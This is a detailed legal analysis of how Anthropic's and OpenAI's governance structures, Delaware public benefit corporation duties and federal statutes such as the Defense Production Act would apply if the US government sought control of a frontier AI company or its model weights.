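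The new share classes would change the effect of an 85% rule. If Anthropic applied that rule to the votes that will exist after the listing, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, to end the trust. Nobody could end it without them. A government that wanted to keep the trust, perhaps because it had already won over the trustees, could do so by buying slightly more than 30% of the Class A shares.

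Mowshowitz instead reads the filing to mean that the founders need the employees, not the public investors, to overrule the trust. Several details fit this reading. Anthropic writes that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, which implies exceptions. It is creating Class E stock for employees other than the founders, with votes on a few matters and no claim on profits, which would make little sense unless Anthropic wanted employees' votes for something specific. The company will also cancel the Class E and Class F shares at the same time if too many founders leave, which suggests that the two classes serve a shared purpose.

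This is good circumstantial support, but the cover contains no override rule or threshold. The certificate and the trust agreement, not the cover, would govern a dispute. How hard the override would be to use depends on what share of the employees' votes the founders need, and on whether employees get one vote each or votes in proportion to their holdings.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has answered only part of the AI Lab Watch criticism. Public investors can no longer threaten the trust, however many shares they buy, but the people who can overrule it are now the managers and staff whose decisions it oversees. The trustees could probably still win an argument with the founders about an ordinary appointment, since calling a vote of the whole workforce would be embarrassing and slow. They would be much less likely to win if the founders believed the company's survival was at stake, as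 they easily might under a government threat.

Employees might well side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, so they would not need to threaten to resign. According to Rijo, those who resigned and joined a competitor would lose their Class E stock. A walkout over a government takeover could therefore leave the vote to the employees who objected least.

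*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* also warns more generally that a trust meant to act against people with enormous incentives has a hard task, and that its drafters could leave it without practical power even if they weren't trying to. Publishing the trust agreement doesn't remove that worry. No one could be confident that the trust's power was real until the trustees had opposed something the founders badly wanted and prevailed.

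### If someone else held the trust's share

If the Class T share left the trust, Anthropic would keep directors bound to the public benefit provisions to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to a Reuters report that KSL carried. Reuters did not describe how the share might reach a new holder, but Anthropic would have little reason to write a rule for this situation if its documents made it impossible.

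The earlier certificate appears to have restricted transfers of the trust's share. The name "Transfer Approval Threshold" suggests that any transfer was meant to need approval from the same large majority of stockholders. Such a restriction would help if officials pressured three trustees into handing over the share, because the other stockholders could object that the transfer was invalid. It would help much less if Congress moved the share by statute, because a valid federal law overrides a private restriction on transfer.

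The directors' continuing duty to the public benefit purpose would be weak protection in either case. If the Department of Commerce held the share and elected four of its own officials as directors, they could conclude in good faith that placing the strongest models under government control was responsible, and record their reasons in the minutes. Selling the models to the highest bidder would be harder to justify under that duty.

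If founders and employees can vote to strip the Class T share of its power whoever holds it, they might be able to use this override, which weakened the trust, against a government that had obtained the share. Critics of the trust have treated the override only as a threat to the mission. They are right as long as the trustees are more committed to the mission than the founders are, but they would be wrong if officials have captured the trust and the founders have not given in.

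This would be difficult to rely on in practice. The new directors could take office and order the company to hand over its models within a day, while a vote of the workforce would probably take weeks. The directors could also dismiss the founders. If founders who lost their jobs also lost their places in Founder LLC, dismissing five of the seven would leave two, and the Class F share would start to expire.

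### After most of the founders have left

Under the expiry rule, a 450-day transition begins if Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days. At the end of the transition, the company redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. The founders would therefore lose their special vote about a year and a half after their number fell below three.

Class A shares would then carry all the general votes instead of 49.9% of them. The Treasury's 10% holding would carry 10% of the vote, and a buyer with more than half of the Class A shares could in time elect every director the trust did not choose. To slow such a buyer down, Anthropic plans to divide the board into three groups once the Class F share is gone. Each group will serve three-year terms, so stockholders will elect only about a third of the board each year. Companies once commonly used this arrangement against hostile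 takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, and describes it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI safety. That may matter less in a dispute with a government than in one over whether a model was safe to release, because experience of public institutions would be at least as useful as experience in AI safety. But the founders would have no vote to counter the trustees', and a government that had won over three trustees would face much less opposition.

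A government that bought 60% of the Class A shares would still not control the board. If the three ordinary seats were spread evenly across the three groups of directors, it would need three annual elections to fill them, and even then the trust's four directors could outvote its three.

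## What directors of a public benefit corporation owe when a government order arrives

The directors have to answer a government order, no matter who elects them. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so the same few state rules determine what their directors owe and to whom.

### The duty to balance

Most of these rules are in sections 362 to 367 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance profit, the interests of the people affected and the public benefit, but does not rank the three. If an agency offered Anthropic $5 billion for a model without its safeguards against mass surveillance, the directors would have to weigh the money against the harm to the people under surveillance and to humanity's long-term benefit. Two careful boards could lawfully reach opposite decisions.

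Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone the agency monitored using Anthropic's model might have a claim against the agency, but could not sue Anthropic's directors for poorly balancing the interests they must weigh.

Stockholders can sue, but section 365(b) protects directors from them too. It treats directors as having met their duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not by itself make a director conflicted. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, section 365(c) says that a failure to balance interests as the statute requires, without a conflict of interest, is not bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on directors' personal liability. This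 matters because Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty.

A PBC must give its stockholders a statement on its public benefit at least every two years, but the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) notes that the law requires no independent audit.

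OpenAI's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. That rule may conflict with their statutory duty to balance competing interests, which a certificate ordinarily cannot override. A court might reconcile the two by letting the mission outweigh the stockholders' interests on those issues. Directors who dropped a safeguard to keep federal revenue could still argue that section 365(b) protected them because their decision was informed and disinterested.

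### Who owns enough stock to sue

Under Section 367, stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. Delaware sets no such minimum for derivative suits in ordinary corporations, according to OpenCasebook, a collection of legal teaching materials. In a derivative suit, a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

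Listing greatly reduces the stake that stockholders of a very large company need. The Standard reports an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, at which a 2% stake would be worth $30 billion. Once the shares are listed, the $2 million threshold applies instead, which is about one part in 750,000 of the company. A pension fund or a group of small investors who pooled their shares could qualify. OpenAI is still private, so its stockholders need the full 2%, or about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. The OpenAI Foundation holds that much, but $10 million of employee stock would be far too little.

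Anthropic's trust probably owns too little stock to sue directors directly for neglecting the mission that the trust exists to protect. Its single share is far less than 2% of the company. The trust cannot sell that share, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, so the share has no obvious market value. The trustees might therefore need to find an investor with $2 million of ordinary stock before they could sue.

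### The one decided case

Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but no court gave a written ruling on what its directors owe until July 2026. According to CNA, the online marketplace Etsy cited the legal uncertainty in 2017 as one reason for not becoming a PBC. Nathan Cook, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes over the state's corporations, gave the ruling in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P* (Cook, 2026). The case involved a small company that had given up control to its funders under pressure, much as an AI company might in a contract takeover or a rescue.

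MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, needed at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025 to satisfy its lenders. Two investment funds, which held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its stock, offered new money the day before the deadline. In return they could convert their debt into stock at a small fraction of the price in MPower's last funding round, which would raise their holding to nearly 85%. They would also appoint seven directors and could veto mergers, new borrowing, and the hiring and firing of managers. A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for better offers and approved the deal in March. Holders of more than half the stock had objected and asked for a vote, but MPower never held one.

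Stockholders with nearly 30% of MPower sued, and Cook dismissed the case without a trial. The stockholders had admitted that the committee was independent and that they could not show gross negligence. They complained about the search for a better price but did not allege that the directors had ignored the students or the public benefit. They also could not show that no sensible person would have approved the deal, because Cook read that test as met only if the company had received essentially nothing in return. The claim that the two funds had helped the directors breach their duties failed too, because under section 365(b) there was no breach.

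These stockholders would have been no better placed if the Treasury had been the funder. But the ruling is weaker evidence than the result suggests, because they gave up much of their case and had not used their right to inspect MPower's records before suing. A plaintiff with minutes showing that the board never discussed the public benefit would have a better argument. Cook also left open whether courts should ask if the balancing was reasonable when control of a PBC changes hands. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera 2026) advises boards to record in their minutes how they considered all three interests. Boards that do this will be harder to sue, whatever they decide.

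### Why a valid order prevails

The balancing duty applies to choices the directors may lawfully make. A Delaware corporation, including a PBC, can pursue only lawful business by lawful means, so directors cannot use the balancing duty to justify disobeying an order that is within the government's powers. Federal law would also override a conflicting state duty, and some federal statutes give companies that comply immunity from certain claims.

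The best-known statement of directors' duty to obey the law comes from *In re Massey Energy*, a 2011 case about a coal company. An explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia had killed miners the year before. Stockholders alleged that Massey's managers had knowingly broken safety laws for profit and that the directors had let them. The judge, Leo Strine, wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". He refused to block the sale of the company, but thought the claims against the directors would survive a motion to dismiss. He reasoned that directors who dislike a law can lobby to change it, but until it changes they must try in good faith to make the company comply.

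Under Strine's reasoning, a director who knowingly breaks a valid law is disloyal to the company, even if the director thinks the law foolish. Massey's chief executive publicly called it silly to think that government inspectors knew more about mine safety than he did. The directors of an AI company might say much the same about federal officials and AI safety. They would have better reason to say it, and a better motive than the one alleged at Massey, but Strine's reasoning doesn't leave much room for either point.

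Not every jurisdiction follows Delaware's rule. Allen Matkins' *What Vice Chancellor Strine Got Wrong In Massey Energy Co* cites an essay by the law professor William Moon that calls Nevada and the Cayman Islands "corporate lawbreaking havens". A company that moved its legal home to Nevada might reduce its directors' exposure to stockholder suits, but it would still face federal penalties for defying a federal order.

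The purpose clause still matters where an order leaves directors a choice. They could cite humanity's long-term benefit as a reason to pay for a lawsuit, ask a judge to suspend the order, or negotiate conditions on how the agency stores the model, but not as a reason to ignore the order after a court had upheld it.

### Comply, comply and sue, or refuse

Take the order from a federal department to deliver Anthropic's strongest model within ten days, without its usual safeguards.

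If the board complies, a stockholder might allege that it sacrificed the mission. The stockholder would have to meet the section 367 threshold and then overcome section 365(b). If the order was valid, the stockholder would have almost no chance of success. The chance would be slightly better if the order was legally doubtful and the board complied without asking a lawyer, because the directors' decision might not have been informed. Secrecy would not necessarily help the stockholder, since directors need only the material information reasonably available to them, and officials might have withheld the rest.

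The stockholder's best argument would be that the directors were not disinterested. A director would have a personal reason to give in if officials had privately threatened them with prosecution or offered them a job. The MPower plaintiffs conceded that the directors in their case were disinterested, so Cook had no reason to decide how much personal pressure would remove the protection.

The trustees could try to replace the directors instead of suing them, but they can't choose a majority of the board on their own. Boston 25 News reports that the trust directly elects only three of the seven directors. It nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal, and the founders are likely to control the committee.

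Complying while suing to overturn the order is the safest course for the directors. A stockholder could object to the cost of the lawsuit or to the damage it did to relations with the government, but a board that took advice and recorded its reasons would almost certainly win. But complying does much less for the mission. A judge who struck down the order six months later could tell the department to delete its copy of the model, but could not undo what the department had already learned from the model or done with it. The directors would do better to ask a judge, within the ten days, to suspend the order. If the judge agreed, they could lawfully withhold the model until the case was decided.

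Refusing the order carries the most legal risk, although much depends on what the directors know. If their lawyers advise that the department has no authority to issue the order, they can refuse and ask a court to decide without knowingly breaking the law. If they lose and keep refusing, they knowingly cause the company to lose money to any fines that follow. A stockholder who sued over those losses would have a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, and the company could not excuse the directors from damages. A court would probably reject the argument that section 365(b) protects any informed and disinterested decision, even an illegal one, because that would let a PBC choose which laws to obey.

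Delaware law would also make it easier for a stockholder to sue directors for defying the order than for complying with it. A claim that directors knowingly broke the law does not enforce the balancing duty, so the minimum shareholding in section 367 should not apply, and a single share could be enough.

An acquisition could end either kind of suit. In 2017 the court dismissed the derivative claims brought by Massey's stockholders because the stockholders had lost standing when the company's sale to Alpha Natural Resources closed, according to Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig* (2017). If a government bought all of Anthropic through a merger, it would normally gain control of any claim that the old directors had surrendered too readily, and it would have little reason to pursue one.

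### Pressure short of an order

Many of these rules support the view that public benefit corporation status adds nothing enforceable. The public cannot sue, the directors choose how to measure their success, and a stockholder who can sue may care mostly about the share price. Experts told Boston 25 News that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society.

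Others think PBC status legally protects directors who want to resist pressure. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reads the MPower ruling to mean that PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests when control changes hands. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) conclude that a disinterested and informed board should have significant protection and flexibility. Simmerman helped Anthropic design its trust, so she is not a neutral observer, but the ruling supports her on this point.

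How much legal protection PBC status adds depends on what officials want. If they threaten to cancel a contract unless Anthropic drops a safeguard, the directors can refuse and accept the loss. The directors of an ordinary company could probably do the same by arguing that the safeguard protected the company's reputation and long-term value. Courts rarely second-guess such business judgments, and Greco and Guarnera describe section 365(b) as a statutory version of the same protection. In a dispute over an ordinary contract, PBC status lets directors be more honest about why they are refusing but adds little legal protection.

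The difference is much larger when control is for sale. Once the directors of an ordinary company have decided to sell control, they must seek the best price, and they could not choose a lower bidder because it would be more careful with the technology. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News that Twitter's directors could not have turned down Elon Musk's high offer merely because they distrusted him with a public forum. This somewhat overstates the rule, since the duty to seek the best price begins only after directors decide to sell. PBC directors can choose a lower bidder they trust more with the technology. If the Treasury bid $1.2 trillion for OpenAI Group and a private buyer bid $1 trillion, the board could prefer the private buyer on mission grounds, assuming the foundation approved.

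The same board could also accept $1 trillion from the Treasury over $1.2 trillion from the private buyer if it believed the government would guard the models better. The legal protection applies to directors whether they give in or resist, so it helps the mission only if they already want to resist.

### How a company stops being a PBC

A PBC can give up its status by amending its certificate. Under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), an ordinary corporation needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a PBC. Since amendments in 2020, the Code has required no special vote to become a PBC or stop being one. The board proposes the change and a majority of the voting power must approve it, unless the certificate requires a larger vote.

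At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% could carry that vote if the certificate treats the change as a general matter and sets no higher threshold. The directors chosen by the trust could still stop the board from proposing the change. OpenAI Group would need the foundation's written approval, because it would have to amend the article that states its mission.

The foundation could not absorb the business through a merger, because the current section 363 bars a nonprofit corporation without stock, such as the foundation, from merging with a PBC. If the foundation's directors wanted to put OpenAI's models back under a charity's direct control before a government took over, they would have to transfer the assets some other way.

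A government that had taken control might want to keep PBC status. Suppose it owned 60% of Anthropic, had gained the power to choose the board, and wanted cheap models for federal agencies. The other stockholders would object to the lost profits. In an ordinary company, they could argue that the directors were neglecting stockholders' interests, but in a PBC the directors could reply that cheap models for public services were part of the public benefit.

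## What United States law lets the government take, and what it leaves standing

A federal order binds OpenAI or Anthropic only if some law authorises it, so a board that received one would first ask its lawyers which law it relied on. Several statutes let the President demand goods from private companies, and a few let him take over their plants. Congress wrote most of them with steel, ships and ammunition in mind, so it is often unclear how they apply to an AI company. Such a company's most valuable property is its models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a model.

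### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike threatened American steel production. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had acted without authority. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a President's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes at the time allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met those conditions.

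Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He reasoned that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has refused. In 1947 Congress had considered letting Presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it, which put Truman in the weakest position. A President who took over Anthropic by executive order alone would probably lose in court too, especially if Congress had recently debated and rejected nationalising AI companies.

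That protection is real, but it works better for steel mills than for software. The Court ruled within eight weeks, and the owners got their mills back in working order. Officials could copy a model's weights in a day, and a ruling eight weeks later could not make the weights secret again. Most officials would also avoid Truman's mistake by first finding a statute that authorized the seizure.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

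The government would probably start with the Defense Production Act of 1950. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the President require any person or company he finds "capable" of the work to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defence, and to perform it ahead of other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he chooses.

The Act reaches well beyond the Pentagon. Presidents can delegate its powers, and several departments have used them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. In March 2020, Trump gave the health secretary power over medical supplies for the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress has extended the Act to cover natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other emergencies, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

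A priority order for access to Anthropic's models might require the company to serve the Department of Energy before its commercial customers. The trustees would keep the Class T share, the certificate of incorporation would not change, and the directors would keep their seats. But the directors could no longer refuse the department or make it wait.

The Act excludes employment contracts, so an order can oblige Anthropic to do a piece of work but cannot oblige a particular researcher to stay and do it. The Act also bars the President from using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. This restriction might stop him from deciding which American companies could use frontier models,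 though it is doubtful that a model is a "material". A House bill, reproduced on the website Bill Sponsor, would limit such control to a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.

An order to a supplier could hurt an AI company more than an order to the company itself. If the President allocated 40% of Amazon's AI chips to a national laboratory, Anthropic might have to delay its next model, and its directors and trustees would have nothing to vote on. Anthropic would probably get no compensation. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steelmaker's whole output, so a customer lost a profitable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court decided in *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923) that the government had not taken the contract and owed the customer nothing.

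The Act also lets the government offer money. On 22 October 2026 Trump invoked it to support oil production with financial incentives, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Companies can decline such incentives, but one that built its data centres with federal loans would find it harder to refuse the government's next request. The Act could therefore also make a contract takeover easier.

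### Whether an order can make a company change its model

The government could easily justify an order under the Act for the service Anthropic already sells to other customers. Lawyers disagree about whether it could also order the company to drop its restrictions on use, or to train a version of the model without its usual refusals.

Officials would point out that the Act's test is what a company is capable of doing, and that a company that can train one model can presumably train another. They would also have a precedent from the 1960s, when the government used the Act to obtain Agent Orange, a herbicide for the war in Vietnam, from chemical companies. The military prescribed the formula and detailed specifications, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Hercules v. United States* (1996).

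The company's best reply is that "priority" means putting one order ahead of others, so it applies only to products the company already supplies. The Commerce Department's rules partly support this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a supplier may reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, as long as it treats customers alike. Anthropic could argue that a retrained model is an item it does not supply, and that its ban on mass surveillance is one of its regular terms. But the department could override these exceptions for a particular order, and a judge would then have to decide whether the Act itself authorizes such an order.

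Another exception covers items that a supplier makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for them in the past two years. A company that kept its strongest model for internal research might rely on this exception. But if it had sold some of the items, the same regulations would require it to accept priority orders up to the quantity or share of production it had sold. A lot would depend on whether a judge treated each new model as a separate item or treated all of a company's models as one product.

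A company has a better argument for refusing an order if performing it would break federal law. The Agriculture Department's version of the rules, in the eCFR, requires a supplier to reject such an order. A company could make the same argument to any department that wanted help with unlawful surveillance, but not to one whose plans were alarming yet lawful.

The closest real dispute arose under a different law. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help investigators unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that the government could not force its engineers to do this work, and that requiring the company to write code was compelled speech. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before any appeals court ruled.

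Courts therefore seem more likely to uphold an order to waive a contractual restriction than an order to retrain a model. A waiver applies to a model the company already has, while retraining would require skilled work from employees whom the Act cannot compel.

### Immunity for companies that comply

A director who doubted an order's legality would still have a strong reason to obey it. Under the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4557), nobody owes damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A director who wilfully disobeyed a valid order could face up to a year in prison.

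Suppose Anthropic handed over a model under a government order, and a judge struck down the order six months later. Anthropic could cite this clause against a stockholder who sought damages for the lost secrecy, or a customer whose work it had delayed. The stockholder would also have to overcome Delaware's protections for directors. If the company were OpenAI Group, the clause would probably also defeat a claim by California's attorney general for damages over a broken commitment.

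But the clause covers only damages and penalties. It does not mention elections, so Anthropic's trustees could still remove directors who had complied too eagerly. It also does not mention injunctions, so a judge could still order the OpenAI Foundation to give the attorney general a notice it owed, unless the federal order validly required secrecy.

The protection may extend to pressure that falls short of a formal order. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering jets late during the Vietnam War, when officials had often pressed the manufacturer informally to put military work first. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted that such pressure could excuse the delay. An AI company might make the same argument after yielding to a telephone call from an official. But it could not expect the government to pay its losses. In *Hercules* the chemical companies sought reimbursement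 for settling veterans' claims over Agent Orange, and the Supreme Court held that the clause gives a defence but no right to repayment.

### Whether the Act is in force in December 2026

The Act's main powers are temporary. They were due to end on 30 September 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December. Both chambers passed the bill containing the extension, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026), and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The government can therefore issue priority orders through 11 December, after which that power will lapse unless Congress acts again.

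Congress last gave the Act a long renewal in 2018, as part of the annual defence authorisation law. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reported that this year's defence bill had stalled in the Senate by late October. It predicted that Congress would either settle its overdue business in December or pass another short extension into early 2027.

A board would be unwise to count on these powers lapsing. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* shows that Congress let them expire in October 1990 and March 1992, and each time restored them months later with retroactive effect. Contracts that a company has already accepted continue after the end date, and the immunity clause has no end date.

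### Taking over a plant

One of the two seizure statutes that Truman did not use is still in force. Section 3816 of the U.S. Code, *Utilization of industry*, lets the President order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. If a company refuses, he can take immediate possession of its plant "or other facility" and have an agency run it. Company officers who wilfully refuse to give such an order the required priority commit a felony punishable by up to three years in prison.

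This statute is broader than the Defense Production Act in one respect. It covers a company that could readily convert its facilities to make what the government wants, and it allows seizure if the company fails to supply the right "kind or quality". A demand for a specially trained military model would fit that wording better than it would fit the Defense Production Act's power to set priorities.

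Other conditions would be harder to meet. Congress must have authorised the item exclusively for the armed forces, which is not true of a general-purpose model on sale to the public, though it might be true of a version built for classified military networks. It is also doubtful that model weights count as an article or material. And the President can seize only a facility "of such person", meaning the company that refused. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so he might gain its offices while the chips stayed with Amazon and Google, because neither had refused an order.

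For any order above $25 million, the President must notify two congressional committees and wait 60 days, during which either chamber can vote to disapprove. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar one-chamber veto, so such a vote might no longer stop an order, but the notice and the wait may still be binding. Officials could try to avoid both by valuing the order at under $25 million. They might be able to defend that value for a copy of a model's weights, because making the copy costs almost nothing.

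A seizure of this kind gives the government possession of a facility, but the company still owns it and must be paid a fair rental. The company's directors keep their seats, its certificate is unaffected, and the mission body can still choose directors. The directors would decide how to use the rent, but an agency would control what the facility produced.

The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* contains another seizure power, which has fewer procedural steps but applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". It covers products that a company usually makes or could make, and it also requires the government to pay a fair rental. The Code's *Procurement of Ships and Material During War* contains a related power to order war material. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and a President might argue that this conflict met the wartime condition. A company would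 reply that Congress meant a war it had declared. Judges have often been reluctant to second-guess Presidents on such questions, so the company could not be confident of winning.

### Emergency economic powers

Once the President declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets him block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He could use it to stop OpenAI from selling a model abroad, or to freeze a foreign investor's shares.

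The President could not ordinarily use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to take a company. The Act allows outright confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only of property belonging to foreign parties he finds responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so this power would not ordinarily apply to them.

Officials might argue that a foreign shareholder, such as the Japanese firm SoftBank at OpenAI, is a foreign national with an interest in the company's models. The company would answer that a shareholder owns shares, not the company's property. The officials' reading would extend the Act to nearly every large listed American company, so there is good reason to expect judges to resist it.

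An order under this Act could still do a company a lot of damage by cutting off customers or investors. It would restrict the company's business without changing who ran it, as a supply-chain-risk designation does by shutting a company's products out of defence work. The trustees and the foundation would still choose the same directors, but those directors might agree to terms they would otherwise have rejected.

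### Taking shares or model weights by eminent domain

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use without the owner's consent. The Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation". The power covers other kinds of property besides land. In *Offield v. New York, New Haven and Hartford Railroad* (1906), the Supreme Court let a railway company use a Connecticut statute to force the sale of the last outside shares in a smaller line. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Secret model weights would probably qualify.

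A federal department needs a statute before it can take anything. The general condemnation laws cover land and buildings, so an agency with the right authority might take the site of a data centre. No general statute lets officials condemn a company's shares or a model's weights. Congress let the Defense Production Act's title on requisitioning property expire in 1953. A separate law lets the government use patented inventions and pay for them afterwards, but it would not help officials obtain weights that the company had kept secret.

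If Congress authorized a takeover, the effect on governance would depend on what officials took. If they took a copy of the weights, they could run the model as they liked, but the company would keep its own copy, its board and its mission body. Taking ordinary shares would give them only a minority of the votes at Anthropic, but taking Anthropic's Class T share or OpenAI's Class N stock would let them replace directors.

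A company could try to stop such a taking by arguing that it had no public use. It would probably fail, because courts accept almost any reasonable public purpose, and national security is a more obvious one than most. The company also usually could not delay the taking until it had been paid. Under *Monsanto*, a court will not block a taking merely because the owner has not yet been paid, as long as a law authorises the taking and the owner can sue for compensation afterwards.

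### A new act of Congress

Congress could give the President any of these missing powers, or exercise them itself. It could transfer a company's models to a federal agency, take the special shares, or appoint a conservator, as regulators already can for failing banks. It could also state that the act applies regardless of Delaware law or any agreement with a state. *Youngstown* would then support the President's actions, because he would be carrying out Congress's decision.

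The Constitution would still require Congress to pay for what it took and forbid it to pass a law that punishes a named company without a trial. A carefully drafted takeover for national security would probably not break the second rule, but one that followed months of threats against a company for criticising the President might.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than law. Democrats are due to control both chambers of the next Congress by wide margins after the November elections, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and they have promised close oversight of the administration's investments. From January, a nationalisation act would need their votes as well as Trump's signature, unless two-thirds of each chamber overrode his veto. But Congress has sometimes moved very fast in an emergency, and a serious AI accident could change many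 votes within a week.

### What state law still governs

A valid federal law overrides the state rules behind a company's certificate of incorporation, a trust or an agreement with an attorney general if the company cannot obey both, or if the state rule would obstruct Congress's purpose. A company cannot escape a federal duty by writing a contrary rule into its certificate, and requiring a promise from the company does not give a state power over a federal department.

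If a valid order gave OpenAI Group ten days to deliver a model to a defence agency and forbade it to tell anyone outside the company, the foundation's safety committee could not use its contract to stop the delivery. The duty to tell California's attorney general about material changes would still apply, except to the extent that a notice would reveal what the order keeps secret. The foundation would keep its right to appoint directors, which would not conflict with the order. The committee would keep its authority over the next model and over the public release of this one.

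The directors would also still owe their ordinary duties on every question the order left open. If they gave the agency two more models than it had requested, the order would not excuse that decision, and the trustees or the foundation could replace them for it.

If the order were invalid, state rules would apply in full, because only valid federal law is supreme. But a director who had obeyed an invalid order under the Defense Production Act would usually not be liable for damages, because Congress validly enacted the Act's immunity clause. A violation of state rules could therefore go without a remedy.

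### What the government would have to pay

Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts base it on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. They generally disregard changes in value caused by the taking itself, so officials could not reduce the compensation by threatening a taking to drive the price down.

The cost makes it unlikely that the government would buy a whole frontier AI company except in an extreme emergency. Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, for example, is more than the $1.1 trillion in discretionary funding that the Pentagon requested for fiscal year 2027.

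If the government took only control of Anthropic, it might owe almost no compensation under the Fifth Amendment. Anthropic's Class T share has no economic rights and the trust cannot sell it, so its market value might be close to zero. Separating control from money protects the trustees from temptation, but it also reduces what a government would have to pay for control, which is what it would most want to take.

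The trustees could argue for more compensation, because a rival AI company would pay a fortune for the right to choose most of Anthropic's directors if it were allowed to own the share. If a court valued that right at even 1% of the company, the price would be $15 billion. Courts sometimes use measures other than market value where there is no market or where market value would be plainly unjust. But a judge might well answer that the trustees could never have sold the share, and that its value to a rival or to the government did not belong to them.

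The Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land* (1979) is discouraging for both mission bodies. The government had taken three nonprofit summer camps from a Lutheran church body and offered their market value of $485,400. The church body wanted about $5.8 million to build equivalent camps. The Court held that market value was enough, even though it would not replace what the camps did for the community. Anthropic's trustees could correctly say that no sum would buy them another frontier AI company to watch over, but under the Court's reasoning that would probably not increase their compensation.

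The OpenAI Foundation is much better placed, because it also owns ordinary shares that have a price. If its stake is now about 22%, it was worth roughly $187 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation. A government that took those shares would owe the foundation something like that sum. The foundation's Class N stock is harder to value. To the extent that this stock's value lies only in its votes, the foundation would face the same problem as Anthropic's trustees.

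The directors would still have to spend the money on the foundation's charitable purpose, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could still sue if they did not. Spending 5% of $187 billion each year would provide more than $9 billion in annual grants, which would make the foundation one of the largest funders of AI safety research in the world. It could fund lawsuits, independent tests of the government's models, or work on defending against those models, but it would have no more authority over them than any other charity.

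A copy of a model's weights would fall somewhere in between. If the agency kept its copy secret and the company went on selling access, a court might award little more than a licence fee. If the weights leaked, the company could lose most of the model's commercial value, but it would have to show that the government was responsible.

### The powers compared

| Power | The board | The certificate | The mission body | Payment |
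| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priority order under the Defense Production Act | Stays, but must accept the order and perform it first | Unchanged | Keeps its appointment rights but cannot block delivery | Contract price |
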